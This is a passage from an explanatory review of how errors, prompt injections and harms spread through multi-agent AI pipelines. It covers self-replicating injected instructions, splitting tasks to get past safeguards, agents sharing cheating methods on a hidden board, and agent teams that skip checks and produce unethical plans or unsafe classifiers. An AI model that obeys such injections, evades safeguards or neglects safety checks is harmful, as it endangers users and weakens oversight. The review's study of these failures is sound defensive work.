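Ganguly and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the chance that IE-Prop gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In one-way chains, carrying risk forward from earlier agents raised the average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655, a gain given as 0.03 in the paper's abstract. Out of 100 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, IE-Prop would put two or three more pairs in the right order but still get about 35 wrong.

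The gain measures only what the earlier history adds, because the version without carried risk already used the previous agent's message and the receiver's response to it. It therefore doesn't show that errors rarely spread. Most of the useful evidence may be in the last exchange. The agents were also small Qwen3 models, with at most 4 billion parameters, in chains of only four. A score of 0.655 is too low for a dependable gate, and IE-Prop can assess an exchange only after the receiver answers. It could still help a developer decide which finished runs to repeat or send to a human.

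### A vote at every step

The strongest evidence that errors need not build up along a chain is the Towers of Hanoi run described earlier, in which Meyerson and colleagues' system made more than a million moves without a mistake. By the compounding formula, a run that long would be practically impossible at the model's ordinary error rate, but the system checked every move before the next agent built on it.

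Each agent received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of all the disks, and returned one move and the resulting position. Most moves needed only a few votes to reach the required lead of three, but one took 18 rounds.

An agent needs only the position of the disks to apply the strategy, so the last agent is as well informed as the first. But in the financial chain, the writer has to trust whatever the analyst passes on.

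If c is the cost of generating one move, s the number of moves in the puzzle, k the required lead, p the chance of getting one move right, and m the number of moves each agent makes, then the expected cost is roughly

csk / (pᵐ⁻¹(2p − 1))

If each agent makes one move with a 99% chance of getting it right, and an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, each move takes about 3.06 answers on average. The whole run therefore costs about three times as much as a single unchecked pass. With the same lead, giving each agent 100 moves would multiply that cost by 2.7, and 1,000 moves would multiply it by about 23,000. An answer containing 1,000 moves is almost never entirely right, so the software would have to request a huge number of answers before enough agreed.

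Small steps also made gpt-4.1-mini the most economical choice. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that reasoning models with higher prices would have cost more in total even if they had never made a mistake.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that voting worked much less well on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a line. With 12 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes only 168 moves, but on a few of them, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, so voting tended to confirm the mistake. Voting at every step solved the puzzle in 16% of runs, and no run succeeded without voting.

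An agent that sees only the current position cannot tell that an earlier move was wrong, so a single bad vote ruins the run. Pushkin and Abbé instead have the model plan eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagree, and they combine plans that start from neighbouring positions. This raised the success rate from 16% to 56%, apparently because the model could notice when a wrong move led to trouble. The hardest moves also differed between models, so a vote among several models might help.

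In the financial chain, voting would suit the researcher's step best. Several agents could read the same filing, and software could compare the figures they extract, though the agents might all misread a confusing table in the same way. The writer's narrative would be as hard to vote on as the patient leaflet.

### Where to place a check

A check is most useful while the checker can still see the original evidence, before an agent turns it into something harder to compare with the source. In the financial chain, this is right after the researcher extracts the figures. Checking then also keeps later agents from working from a false premise.

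Early checks have worked in other tasks too. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) used software to check mathematical identities while a model was still reasoning. Of the wrong answers in which the software detected a violation, 21% to 51% became correct after it intervened. *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework for Multi-Document Summarization using LLMs and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) added random false names and relations to a news summariser's material, and an early filter rejected all of them. Random noise is probably easier to reject than a plausible wrong figure, so this result is weaker support.

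Checking every step can be slow and expensive. *Sherlock* (2025) found that a single verifier could increase the time a task took by up to 28.9 times and its cost by up to 53.2 times. Singh and Pawar's matcher added only about 0.9 seconds across three handoffs because it made no model calls. Developers have little reason to skip any step when software like this is available, but if each check needs a model, they should start with the steps after which the evidence becomes hardest to recover.

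An early check cannot catch mistakes that later agents make. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) analyses a theoretical chain in which each check covers only the errors a stage inherits. If every stage spoils 2% of items and every check catches half of the inherited errors, the share of bad items eventually settles at about 3.9%. Perfect checks would still leave 2%, because nothing checks the last stage's own work.

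A pipeline therefore also needs a check after its last worker, with access to the original documents and the power to stop the report or send it back. In Singh and Pawar's chain, the reviewer didn't have the filing, and the end check could not act on what it found.

Developers can also have each agent pass on the source of every figure and the calculation behind every percentage, so that a checker can trace the adviser's recommendation back to the filing. Singh and Pawar suggested structured messages of this kind but did not test them. A page reference would let a checker at any later stage look up the real figure, though it would not itself correct the $58 million.

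## How jailbreaks and injected instructions pass from agent to agent

A false cost figure can pass down a chain of agents because each agent does its ordinary job with the figure it receives. An injected instruction spreads only if the agent that reads it follows it and also writes it into its own output in a form that the next agent will follow.

### The conditions for one hop

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a web page about painkillers, hoping that it will reach the agent that sends leaflets to the printer. Each move from one agent to the next is a hop, and a hop happens only if:

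- the first agent reads the page
- it follows the instruction instead of treating it as part of the page's content
- it reproduces the instruction in its own output
- the next agent trusts that output enough to act on it.

If each rate counts only the cases in which the earlier conditions held, the chance that a hop succeeds is the product of the four rates. The table uses invented rates and assumes that all three hops are equally likely to succeed.

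| Injection | Reads | Follows | Reproduces | Next agent trusts | One hop | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not ask for copies | 95% | 60% | 10% | 80% | 4.6% | 0.01% |
| Asks for copies, moderately persuasive | 90% | 70% | 60% | 80% | 30% | 2.8% |
| Asks for copies, very persuasive | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 81% | 54% |

In the second row, each condition is more likely than not to hold, yet the instruction rarely survives three hops. For an even chance of surviving all three, it would need a 79% chance of passing each hop, which means about a 94% chance for each condition. Halving the probability of any one condition at every hop cuts the chance of surviving three hops to an eighth of its previous value.

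An extra agent can therefore lower or raise the risk. If it sits between the web and the agent that controls the printer, the attack has to survive one more hop. But if the new agent reads web pages itself, it gives the attacker another way in, and if it can also send leaflets to the printer, the attack doesn't have to pass to another agent.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) uses the same model in a shorter form. If S(1) is the chance that an attack infects at least one agent and p is the chance of each further hop, the chance of reaching hop h is

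S(h) = S(1) × pʰ⁻¹

Results from *AgentWorm* (2026) fit this formula well. In chains of up to five hops, attacks that agents reworded had a hop rate of 74% and travelled 3.0 hops on average. The formula gives 2.99 if the first hop always succeeds. Attacks that agents passed on unaltered travelled more than 4.0 hops on average.

How much an agent trusts a message also depends on where it comes from. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a six-agent system that analysed financial documents. Injections made an agent overstep its role in 43% of attempts when they arrived in a tool's output, 31% when they arrived in another agent's message, and 19% when they came from the user. These figures are on the high side because Paul and Nandy tested three older models and reported the highest rate for each type of attack. The attacks also differed between routes, so the figures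 do not prove that agents trust tools more than other agents.

### The first demonstrations

In *Agent Smith* (February 2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs and exchanged images. They put one specially altered image into one agent's memory. After 27 to 31 rounds of chat, almost every agent was infected and behaving harmfully.

The set-up made it very easy for the image to pass from agent to agent. Ordinary software stored and retrieved the image, so the agents didn't have to copy it and couldn't distort it. The agents also all used the same model, so an image that worked on one was likely to work on the rest.

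Gu and colleagues also worked out when such an infection would die out. In each round, half of the agents ask questions and half answer, and only a questioner can infect its partner. If β is the chance that an infected questioner does so, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round, the infected share c changes at the rate

βc(1 − c) / 2 − γc

The infection dies out if β is at most 2γ. Otherwise, the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β. For example, if β is 80% and γ is 10%, three quarters of the agents end up infected. With the same β, none do if γ is 40% or more.

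*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, October 2024) showed that injected text could spread from agent to agent. Injections that told agents to copy them could travel through the system, while others rarely got past two agents. When each agent saw only its neighbour's message, a single agent that did not pass the instruction on was enough to stop the spread.

### Which agent stops the spread

More recently, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, measured whether a hop between agents fails at the sender or the receiver. They let pairs of agents exchange messages for a short session and then wiped the conversation, so an instruction could survive only if an agent had saved it in a file. The instructions were to pass the request on and to take an action, which ranged from leaving an advertisement on the computer to deleting the user's files. An automated search had selected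 the wordings that spread best.

The next table separates the two halves of a hop from one agent to another. The software loads an agent's identity file into that agent's standing instructions at the start of every session.

| Where the sender kept the instruction | Sender passed it on | Receiver adopted it, if sent | Whole hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 77% | 71% | 55% |
| Another file | 32% | 53% | 17% |

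Senders that kept the instruction outside the identity file mostly failed to mention it, often because they overlooked or dismissed it. At these rates, an instruction would survive three hops 17% of the time through identity files and 0.5% through other files. About 88% of infected agents used the identity file, so the average chance of the instruction surviving each hop stayed close to one half along the chain.

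An infection that passes from one agent to the next half the time soon dies out in a single chain, but it can keep spreading if each agent meets several others. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an infection tends to grow when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of passing it on at each meeting. If p is 55%, meeting two others is enough. How many others an agent can reach depends on the network's shape and on whether the agent is at a hub or at the edge.

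Rewording can weaken an attack without stopping its spread. In another experiment, the messages promoted ideas such as AI welfare or the dominance of one country. Some lost their original content but kept spreading just as well. One that began by promoting American dominance became a remark about the agents' dependence on a type of computer. The versions that kept their content typically told agents to copy the text word for word.

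*Thought Virus* describes how a bias can spread between agents without explicit instructions. Text with no apparent connection to a concept can bias a model towards that concept, and one agent biased in this way influenced a whole network of six. The bias weakened from agent to agent but did not disappear. A filter that looks for instructions would probably miss this kind of spread.

### What makes agents resist

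In the tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, susceptibility varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on the harmful instructions even when they were already in its identity file. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers had developed the instructions on Haiku, so other models could have resisted partly because the instructions weren't tailored to them. That does not explain Sonnet's result, because an attempt to develop even harmless self-spreading instructions for Sonnet also failed.

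A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, and the search found no wording that reliably overcame it. Some warned agents even persuaded the sender to delete the instruction. Giving agents a coding task also reduced the spread, though mainly because infected agents focused on the task and forgot to pass the instruction on. Agents were more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network, and the same search found no instruction that spread through posts on a simulated one.

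Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but currently limited. But their agents had no reason of their own to want what the messages offered, and that may not always be true. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how agents in the breach of Hugging Face shared attack methods on a hidden message board. At least one agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue.

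No outsider had injected anything in that case. Anderson cautions that the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat on their task, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the evaluation and used models that refused fewer hacking requests than usual.

### A pipeline that passed the attack on

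*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested injection in a fixed pipeline of ten agents. An orchestrator and a planner divided the task. Two researchers, an analyst and a coder then worked in parallel. A reviewer and a critic checked their work, a summariser wrote the answer, and a validator checked it.

The researchers ran the pipeline with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. Without an attack, the pipeline answered 80% of tasks correctly. They then did 1,080 attack runs, split among four types of attack.

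In 61% to 72% of runs, depending on the model, content injected through retrieval crossed at least two hops without any agent flagging it. If the content was equally likely to pass each hop, that chance was 78% to 85% per hop. The content typically travelled four to six hops, and the pipeline recovered the correct answer in fewer than 10% of cases.

The checking agents had little information to test the work against. The reviewer checked whether it followed the plan, while the critic and the validator checked whether it was consistent. But outputs may agree perfectly when several agents have built on the same injected claim, and, as in the financial chain, a checker without the original evidence has nothing to compare them with. Messages also moved only forwards, so a checker that noticed a problem could not have sent the researchers back to look again.

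The checkers did better when an impostor replaced a legitimate agent. The impostor's output was accepted and passed on in 76% to 78% of runs, but accuracy fell less than under the other attacks. Bappy and colleagues conclude that the checking agents filtered out some of the false material. This may be because honest agents working in parallel still produced answers that contradicted the impostor's. Even so, the pipeline recovered the correct answer at most 22% of the time.

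Of the four attacks, injection reduced accuracy the most, and Bappy and colleagues call it the most effective, but it had the lowest success rate. The other three succeeded in 76% to 86% of runs, though the rates are not directly comparable because each attack had its own definition of success.

For the same reason, they have only weak support for their broader conclusion that vulnerability depends on the pipeline and hardly at all on the model. Their evidence is that success rates varied more between attacks than between models. They also offer a formula for attack success that leaves out the model, but this assumes the conclusion. The three models did behave fairly similarly in this pipeline, whereas those in *Mind Viruses* ranged from immune to highly susceptible.

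### Group chats in which it mostly failed

In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (October 2026) found much less spread. They put three agents based on a small Llama 3 model into a group chat with a simulated user. They gave one agent a secret and instructed it not to reveal it. Attempts to extract the secret mostly failed. In one case the agent revealed it, but neither of the other agents repeated it.

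Attempts to make the agents break other rules, such as a ban on a particular word, succeeded 0% to 40% of the time. Results varied even more when a root agent passed requests to specialised agents. A request for a protected file succeeded in all five runs with one wording and in two of five with another.

The two studies measured different things. Bappy and colleagues measured whether injected content kept moving through a pipeline in which each agent had to use the previous agent's output. In the group chat, the other agents had no task that required the secret, could all see it once it was revealed, and had instructions not to ask about it. The fact that they didn't repeat it is therefore weak evidence of whether they would have obeyed a harmful instruction from the first agent.

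Every agent in the group also received the user's message, so an attack on the agents' rules could reach each one directly rather than through another agent. Qiao and colleagues noticed that a prompt that worked on one agent usually worked on the others. This is a shared weakness, like similar gates missing the same cases, and it looks like spread between agents only if nobody checks which agents read the original message.

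The group-chat tests also had only three to five runs each. If an attack fails five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%. The evidence that leaked secrets do not spread comes from a single leak.

Qiao and colleagues' tests on single agents show how much the second condition, following the instruction, can vary. When a web page contained a hidden instruction, an agent without safeguards obeyed it in 90% to 98% of runs. Telling the agent only what not to do made almost no difference, but a prompt that also specified how to respond to such instructions reduced the rate to between 0% and 4%.

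### A model's judgment and a fixed rule

A pipeline can prevent a harmful action even after the instruction behind it has spread between agents. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of preventing such actions in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. In their four-agent pipeline, a language model acting as a validator decided whether to approve each task before an executor carried it out. The executor could also apply a fixed authorisation rule, written in ordinary code, that listed which actions were allowed on which data.

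When a retrieved document falsely claimed that the task already had approval, the validator blocked every unsafe task, but also 49% to 59% of the legitimate ones, apparently because the claim made it more likely to reject any task. Adding an agent that removed such claims before the validator saw them reduced the share of legitimate tasks blocked from 49% to 7%. The validator then approved 3 of 72 unsafe tasks, but the rule stopped those three.

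In a second test, Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with a compromised version that approved everything. The executor carried out every unsafe task without the rule and none with it.

The model stopped this attack, but the false claim was conspicuous, and a subtler one might have succeeded. The rule does not depend on the text of the retrieved document, so no wording there can change what it allows. But because the researchers wrote both the rule and the tasks, the perfect score shows only that the software enforced the rule. Such a rule also cannot check content, so if it allows the writer to publish leaflets, it will allow a leaflet that recommends the attacker's brand.

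Digital signatures on approvals did not help against an attacker who had the signing key. A signature shows who sent a message, but an agent that has obeyed an injection can still sign its output. However, Paul and Nandy found that signing messages and recording their origin reduced the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. They attribute this to attackers being unable to forge signatures, so the result probably does not extend to compromised agents that can sign harmful messages.

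Combining signing with content checks at every handoff, limits on each agent's tools and monitoring of message patterns reduced the success rate across all their attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. Nobody adapted the attacks to these defences, so the lower figure has the same weakness as fixed tests of gates around a single model. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reports that a system by James Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped every attack on one multi-agent benchmark. On another benchmark, its task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards on individual agents.

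### Splitting a harmful task

An attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts can succeed even if no agent obeys a hidden instruction or passes anything dangerous to another.

Suppose a model would accept a harmful request 1% of the time. If an attacker can split the request into six parts, and agents accept each part 90% of the time, they will accept all six about 53% of the time. Using more parts gives agents more chances to refuse, but this may matter little if each part looks innocent enough.

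*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied a related method that splits a task between two models. A capable model did the difficult but harmless part, and a weaker model that seldom refused did the easy but harmful part. In one test, the task was to write working software with a deliberate security flaw.

Claude 3 Opus never produced such software by itself, because it refused. Llama 2 70B produced it in 2% of attempts, or 3.3% when it did both parts of the task. Together, the two models succeeded in 43% of attempts. Claude 3 Opus produced nothing harmful even when the models worked together, so a gate on its output would not have stopped the misuse.

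The combination worked in this experiment because each model made up for what the other lacked. Splitting the task was not enough, since neither model achieved much when it did both parts alone. The benefit also depended on the weaker model, as Mistral 7B already succeeded 24% of the time alone and adding Claude 3 Opus roughly doubled that. GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact rates are uncertain, but grading errors could not easily explain the jump from about 3% to 43%.

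These models are old, but a current product could have the same combination if it uses a powerful model for difficult work and a cheaper one with weaker safeguards for the rest.

Attackers have used task splitting in practice. In September 2025, a group known as GTG-1002 used Anthropic's Claude Code agents against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of cyberattacks, records that the operators broke the attacks into separate tasks and gave the agents false personas. According to Anderson, the operators had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking pieces, which other Claude agents carried out.

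Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) made the incident public. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the intrusions succeeded and that Anthropic later banned the accounts. Because the operators also used personas, the incident does not show how much they would have achieved by splitting up the task alone.

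The method still worked in 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, reports that the security group Cisco Talos found from attackers' prompt logs that the attackers had got past safeguards by splitting tasks across several sessions and claiming ownership.

Adding a gate to each agent does little against this kind of attack, because each gate receives the same harmless-looking part as the agent it checks. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues that found monitoring agents one at a time fails for this reason. A monitor that receives all the parts together has a better chance of catching the attack, and so does an orchestrator that receives the whole request before anyone divides it. But if the attacker divides the task first and sends the parts to different companies' models, as Jones and colleagues did, no single company can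 see the whole task.

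## Why agents in a team check less than an agent working alone

Dividing a task can also cause harm when nobody is attacking the pipeline. An agent that receives one piece of the work may never check the finished product, because checking isn't part of its job or because another agent could do it. The formulas for stacked gates leave this out, since they assume that adding agents doesn't make the others less careful. Psychologists first studied the tendency to act less on a problem because others could act in people, and they call it diffusion of responsibility.

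### Bystanders

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students talk to each other over an intercom from separate rooms. One of the voices was a recording of a speaker who then seemed to have a seizure. Some students believed only they could hear it, and others believed one or four other students could hear it too.

| Other listeners | Student reported it before the fit ended | Time to report | Chance that at least one listener would report it |
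|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column gives the chance that at least one of n listeners reports the seizure. It uses Darley and Latané's formula, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is each listener's chance of reporting it. Each student was much less likely to act when others were listening, but the larger number of listeners almost exactly offset this. The victim would still have waited longer for help from a group. After 45 seconds, the chance that someone had reported the seizure was roughly 50% with a lone listener and zero with a group of five. These figures are rough because each row is based on only 13 to 26 students.

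Darley and Latané suggest that listeners share the responsibility for helping and any later blame, and that each can assume someone else is already helping. Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so indifference does not explain their failure to act.

They also could not find out what the other listeners were doing. People on a street can see each other. *The Helpful Bystander* (Discover Society, 2019) describes a study of CCTV footage from three countries in which at least one bystander, and typically three or four, helped in nine out of ten public conflicts. Each person may still have been less likely to help than they would have been alone.

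The same arithmetic applies to gates. Suppose a gate working alone misses 10% of bad items, and a developer adds a second gate like it. If their misses are independent, the pair misses more than the original gate did only if each gate's miss rate rises above 32%. If their misses are as correlated as those of Yang's two judges (φ = 0.43), that threshold falls to about 19%.

### Guards who rely on each other

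After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at US nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could reduce security for three reasons. One of the new guards might secretly work for the attackers. Guards might make less effort because they rely on each other, which he called social shirking. Managers who feel safer might also take more risks.

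Sagan describes a later case in *On the Brink*, in The American Scholar. In August 2007, a US bomber mistakenly carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. Nobody had double-checked the missiles, because everyone assumed someone else would.

*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem. That is only a guess, since the reviewers could also have shared a blind spot.

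How much shirking matters depends on how quickly each guard's effort falls as guards are added. In Sagan's model, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a loss proportional to each guard's current chance is more plausible. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops the attack, calculated by applying the bystander formula to Sagan's and Bunn's assumptions.

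| Guards | Each extra guard takes off 15 points | Each takes off 15% | Each takes off 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards are useless under Sagan's assumption but almost never fail under the mildest one. Bunn points out that there was no public data on which assumption is right, and that adding guards could make each one more effective. Some guards at US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay.

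Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's argument and concluded that shirking alone wastes effort but does not reduce security. In the model, however, 12 guards provide less security than 10, because each becomes only 70% as effective. It takes about 18 shirking guards to match 10 who do their full share.

Bunn wanted to settle the question with data from mock attacks. Such data is easier to collect for AI agents, because researchers can run the same task many times with different teams.

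### Teams that met business goals at the expense of ethics

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same model, using 12 tasks that each set a business goal against an ethical one. Ten were consulting projects based on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised, and two were software projects. On average, teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones.

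In one consulting task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months. It noted that its most profitable customers were often poorer or minority households, who refinanced their loans and paid late fees. A single agent refused to target these customers and proposed financial education and clearer fees instead. Language model judges gave its proposal 2 out of 7 for business value and 7 out of 7 for ethics.

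One team proposed targeting postcodes where household incomes were below $45,000, encouraging refinancing every 18 months, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. The plan scored 5.5 for business value and 2.5 for ethics, and its proposals were fairly typical. On this task, Shen and colleagues report average ethics scores of 1.0 for single agents and 0.35 for teams, on a scale from 0 to 1.

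Single agents refused more often, and refusals usually received very high ethics scores. When the researchers left out refusals, the gap across the consulting tasks fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the seven-point scale, so refusals explain only part of it. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical, but only one person rated each proposal.

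The transcripts suggest two reasons for the difference. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics, whereas single agents worked on the whole problem. When some agents in a team did raise concerns, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

One of the software teams had to build a news recommender that attracted many views while avoiding misinformation. One agent wrote in the documentation that the system would minimise misinformation, but another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more they looked like misinformation. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. This looks more like a mistake than a deliberate trade-off, and an agent that ran the finished system and read its recommendations could have caught it.

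The software teams had reviewers, but the reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make agents check their own work less, because each agent assumes that safety is someone else's responsibility. This is their interpretation of transcripts, which they did not test by removing the reviewers.

The gap also depended on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks and a medical task but was just as large on the news recommender. GPT-4.1 showed little gap because it scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team.

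### A sepsis classifier built by nine agents

In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers then studied why the gap arises. They set up a team of nine agents, all running on the same Claude model. A manager split a software task into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. The coders shared a folder of files but could not message each other. For comparison, one agent did the whole task alone.

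The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and every missed case of sepsis is fatal. The researchers tested each program on 100 patient records, including 28 sepsis cases.

The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which costs $1,445 per patient on average even if the program treats nobody unnecessarily. The budget covers treatment for only 14, so a program that meets it misses at least half of the sepsis cases.

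The safety score measured the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. The team's average score was lower than a single agent's by 59.5 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the drop equals about 17 more missed patients out of 28.

### Testing, discovering and fixing

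To find out what the teams did differently, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of every run and record whether any agent had:

- tested the assembled program on real patient data and looked at the results
- discovered harm in actual results, such as many missed sepsis cases
- tried to fix the harm, for example by changing the code or asking another agent to do so.

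It also recorded whether agents said someone else should fix the problem or argued that the problem did not need fixing. It could answer yes only if it could quote evidence from the transcript.

Although a team has nine chances to record a yes and a single agent has one, teams of Mythos Preview agents tested less often than single agents, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they discovered. In the intercom experiment, the extra listeners made up for each person's hesitation, but the extra agents did not do so here.

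Srinivasan and colleagues then used 1,054 runs across all five models to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours could explain. The table shows how many points a single agent would be ahead of a team if both had behaved the same way.

| Behaviours held equal | Single agent's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and discovering | 16.8 points |
| Testing, discovering and fixing | 3.9 points |

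The three behaviours together account for 84% of the gap, and the remaining 3.9 points could be due to chance. The largest drop comes when fixing is added, but testing also matters because agents can fix only the harm they have discovered, and they usually need a test to discover it.

In the same analysis, a run in which agents tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it scored about 28 points higher than a run in which they did none of these things. Discovering harm without trying to fix it was associated with a lower score, presumably because agents can discover harm only if the program is causing it.

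The researchers chose at random which runs used a team, so the team set-up caused the lower scores. They did not control whether agents tested or fixed anything, so the 84% is weaker evidence about the cause. The model that read the transcripts was also given each run's final score, which may have influenced its answers despite instructions not to let it.

Coders in a team may check less partly because nobody told them to check the whole program, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In one version of the experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, in any module. This did not reliably close the gap. They also acknowledge that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that ignores its limits can cause harm too.

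### Which changes to the team helped

Srinivasan and colleagues tried three kinds of review: each coder had its own reviewer, the coders reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everything. Coders had to revise their work until the reviewer approved it. None of the three reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, possibly because each reviewer still had to approve one module at a time.

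Making the manager responsible for safety did not reliably help either. In that version, coders had to report any safety concern to the manager, but they could only report problems they noticed.

Two other changes worked better. In one, the manager put a single coder in charge of the safety of the finished system and let it change any file. In the other, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the basic team's safety score and, for comparison, how many points higher than the basic team the single agent scored.

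| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 54.2 | 15.9 | −2.8 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Safety document | 53.5 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| Safety lead | 78.9 | 23.1 | 37.6 | 15.9 | −0.6 |
| Document and lead | 84.2 | 29.0 | 36.1 | 19.1 | 10.9 |
| Single agent | 59.5 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Only the document and the lead together worked reliably across the models. The combination also improved the worst runs, which matter most if a single bad program could reach a hospital. With Mythos Preview, the improved team caught about 25 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a single agent. Catching more cases generally meant treating more patients, which cost more money.

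The document and the lead seem to work in different ways. Testing, discovering and fixing explain 76% of the average improvement from the lead, but 6% of the improvement from the document. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made the coders more cautious when writing their own modules, but didn't make anyone check the finished program more often.

The group chat helped Mythos Preview a lot but barely helped some other models. Talking to each other may let capable agents agree on who will check the whole system, but developers cannot rely on this.

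### Where the other tasks differed

Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a news recommender like the one described earlier. The agents had to write a program to pick 50 of 90 articles, half of which were misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its gap on another, and more capable models did not consistently have larger or smaller gaps.

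The safety lead also helped much less on this task. On average, a single agent scored 12.4 points higher than the basic team. Adding the lead alone raised the team's score by only 1.5 points, adding the document alone raised it by 5.3, and adding both raised it by 8.5.

Diffusion of responsibility explains less here too. Testing, discovering and fixing account for only 16% of the gap, and even that could be due to chance. Agents in the basic teams discovered harm in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. A safety lead can hardly fix a problem it does not notice, and misinformation in a list of articles may be harder to recognise than a missed diagnosis in labelled patient data.

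In the consulting tasks, which had no program to test, teams of 11 or 12 agents exchanged messages while one agent wrote the proposal. With Opus 4.1, the teams again produced less ethical proposals than a single agent. Adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's, and also adding a safety document raised them further. Opus 4.7 had a gap in some conditions, and the other models had smaller gaps.

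Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned those scores. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, largely agreed, but two models from the same company may share biases. The researchers also left out runs that produced no proposal, which removed 124 of the 150 runs in one single-agent set. If many of those agents refused for ethical reasons, the comparison understates how much more cautious single agents were than teams.

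### What the experiments can and cannot establish

The sepsis and recommender tasks made failure on at least one goal unavoidable. The recommender could not fill its list and meet its safety goal of at most 5% misinformation, because only 45 of the 90 articles were genuine and any list of 50 had to include at least 5 false ones (10%). Forced choices make differences between agents easy to measure, but they probably exaggerate how often such differences matter in ordinary work, where goals can align. A wrong dose in a pharmacy leaflet, for example, is bad for both patients and business.

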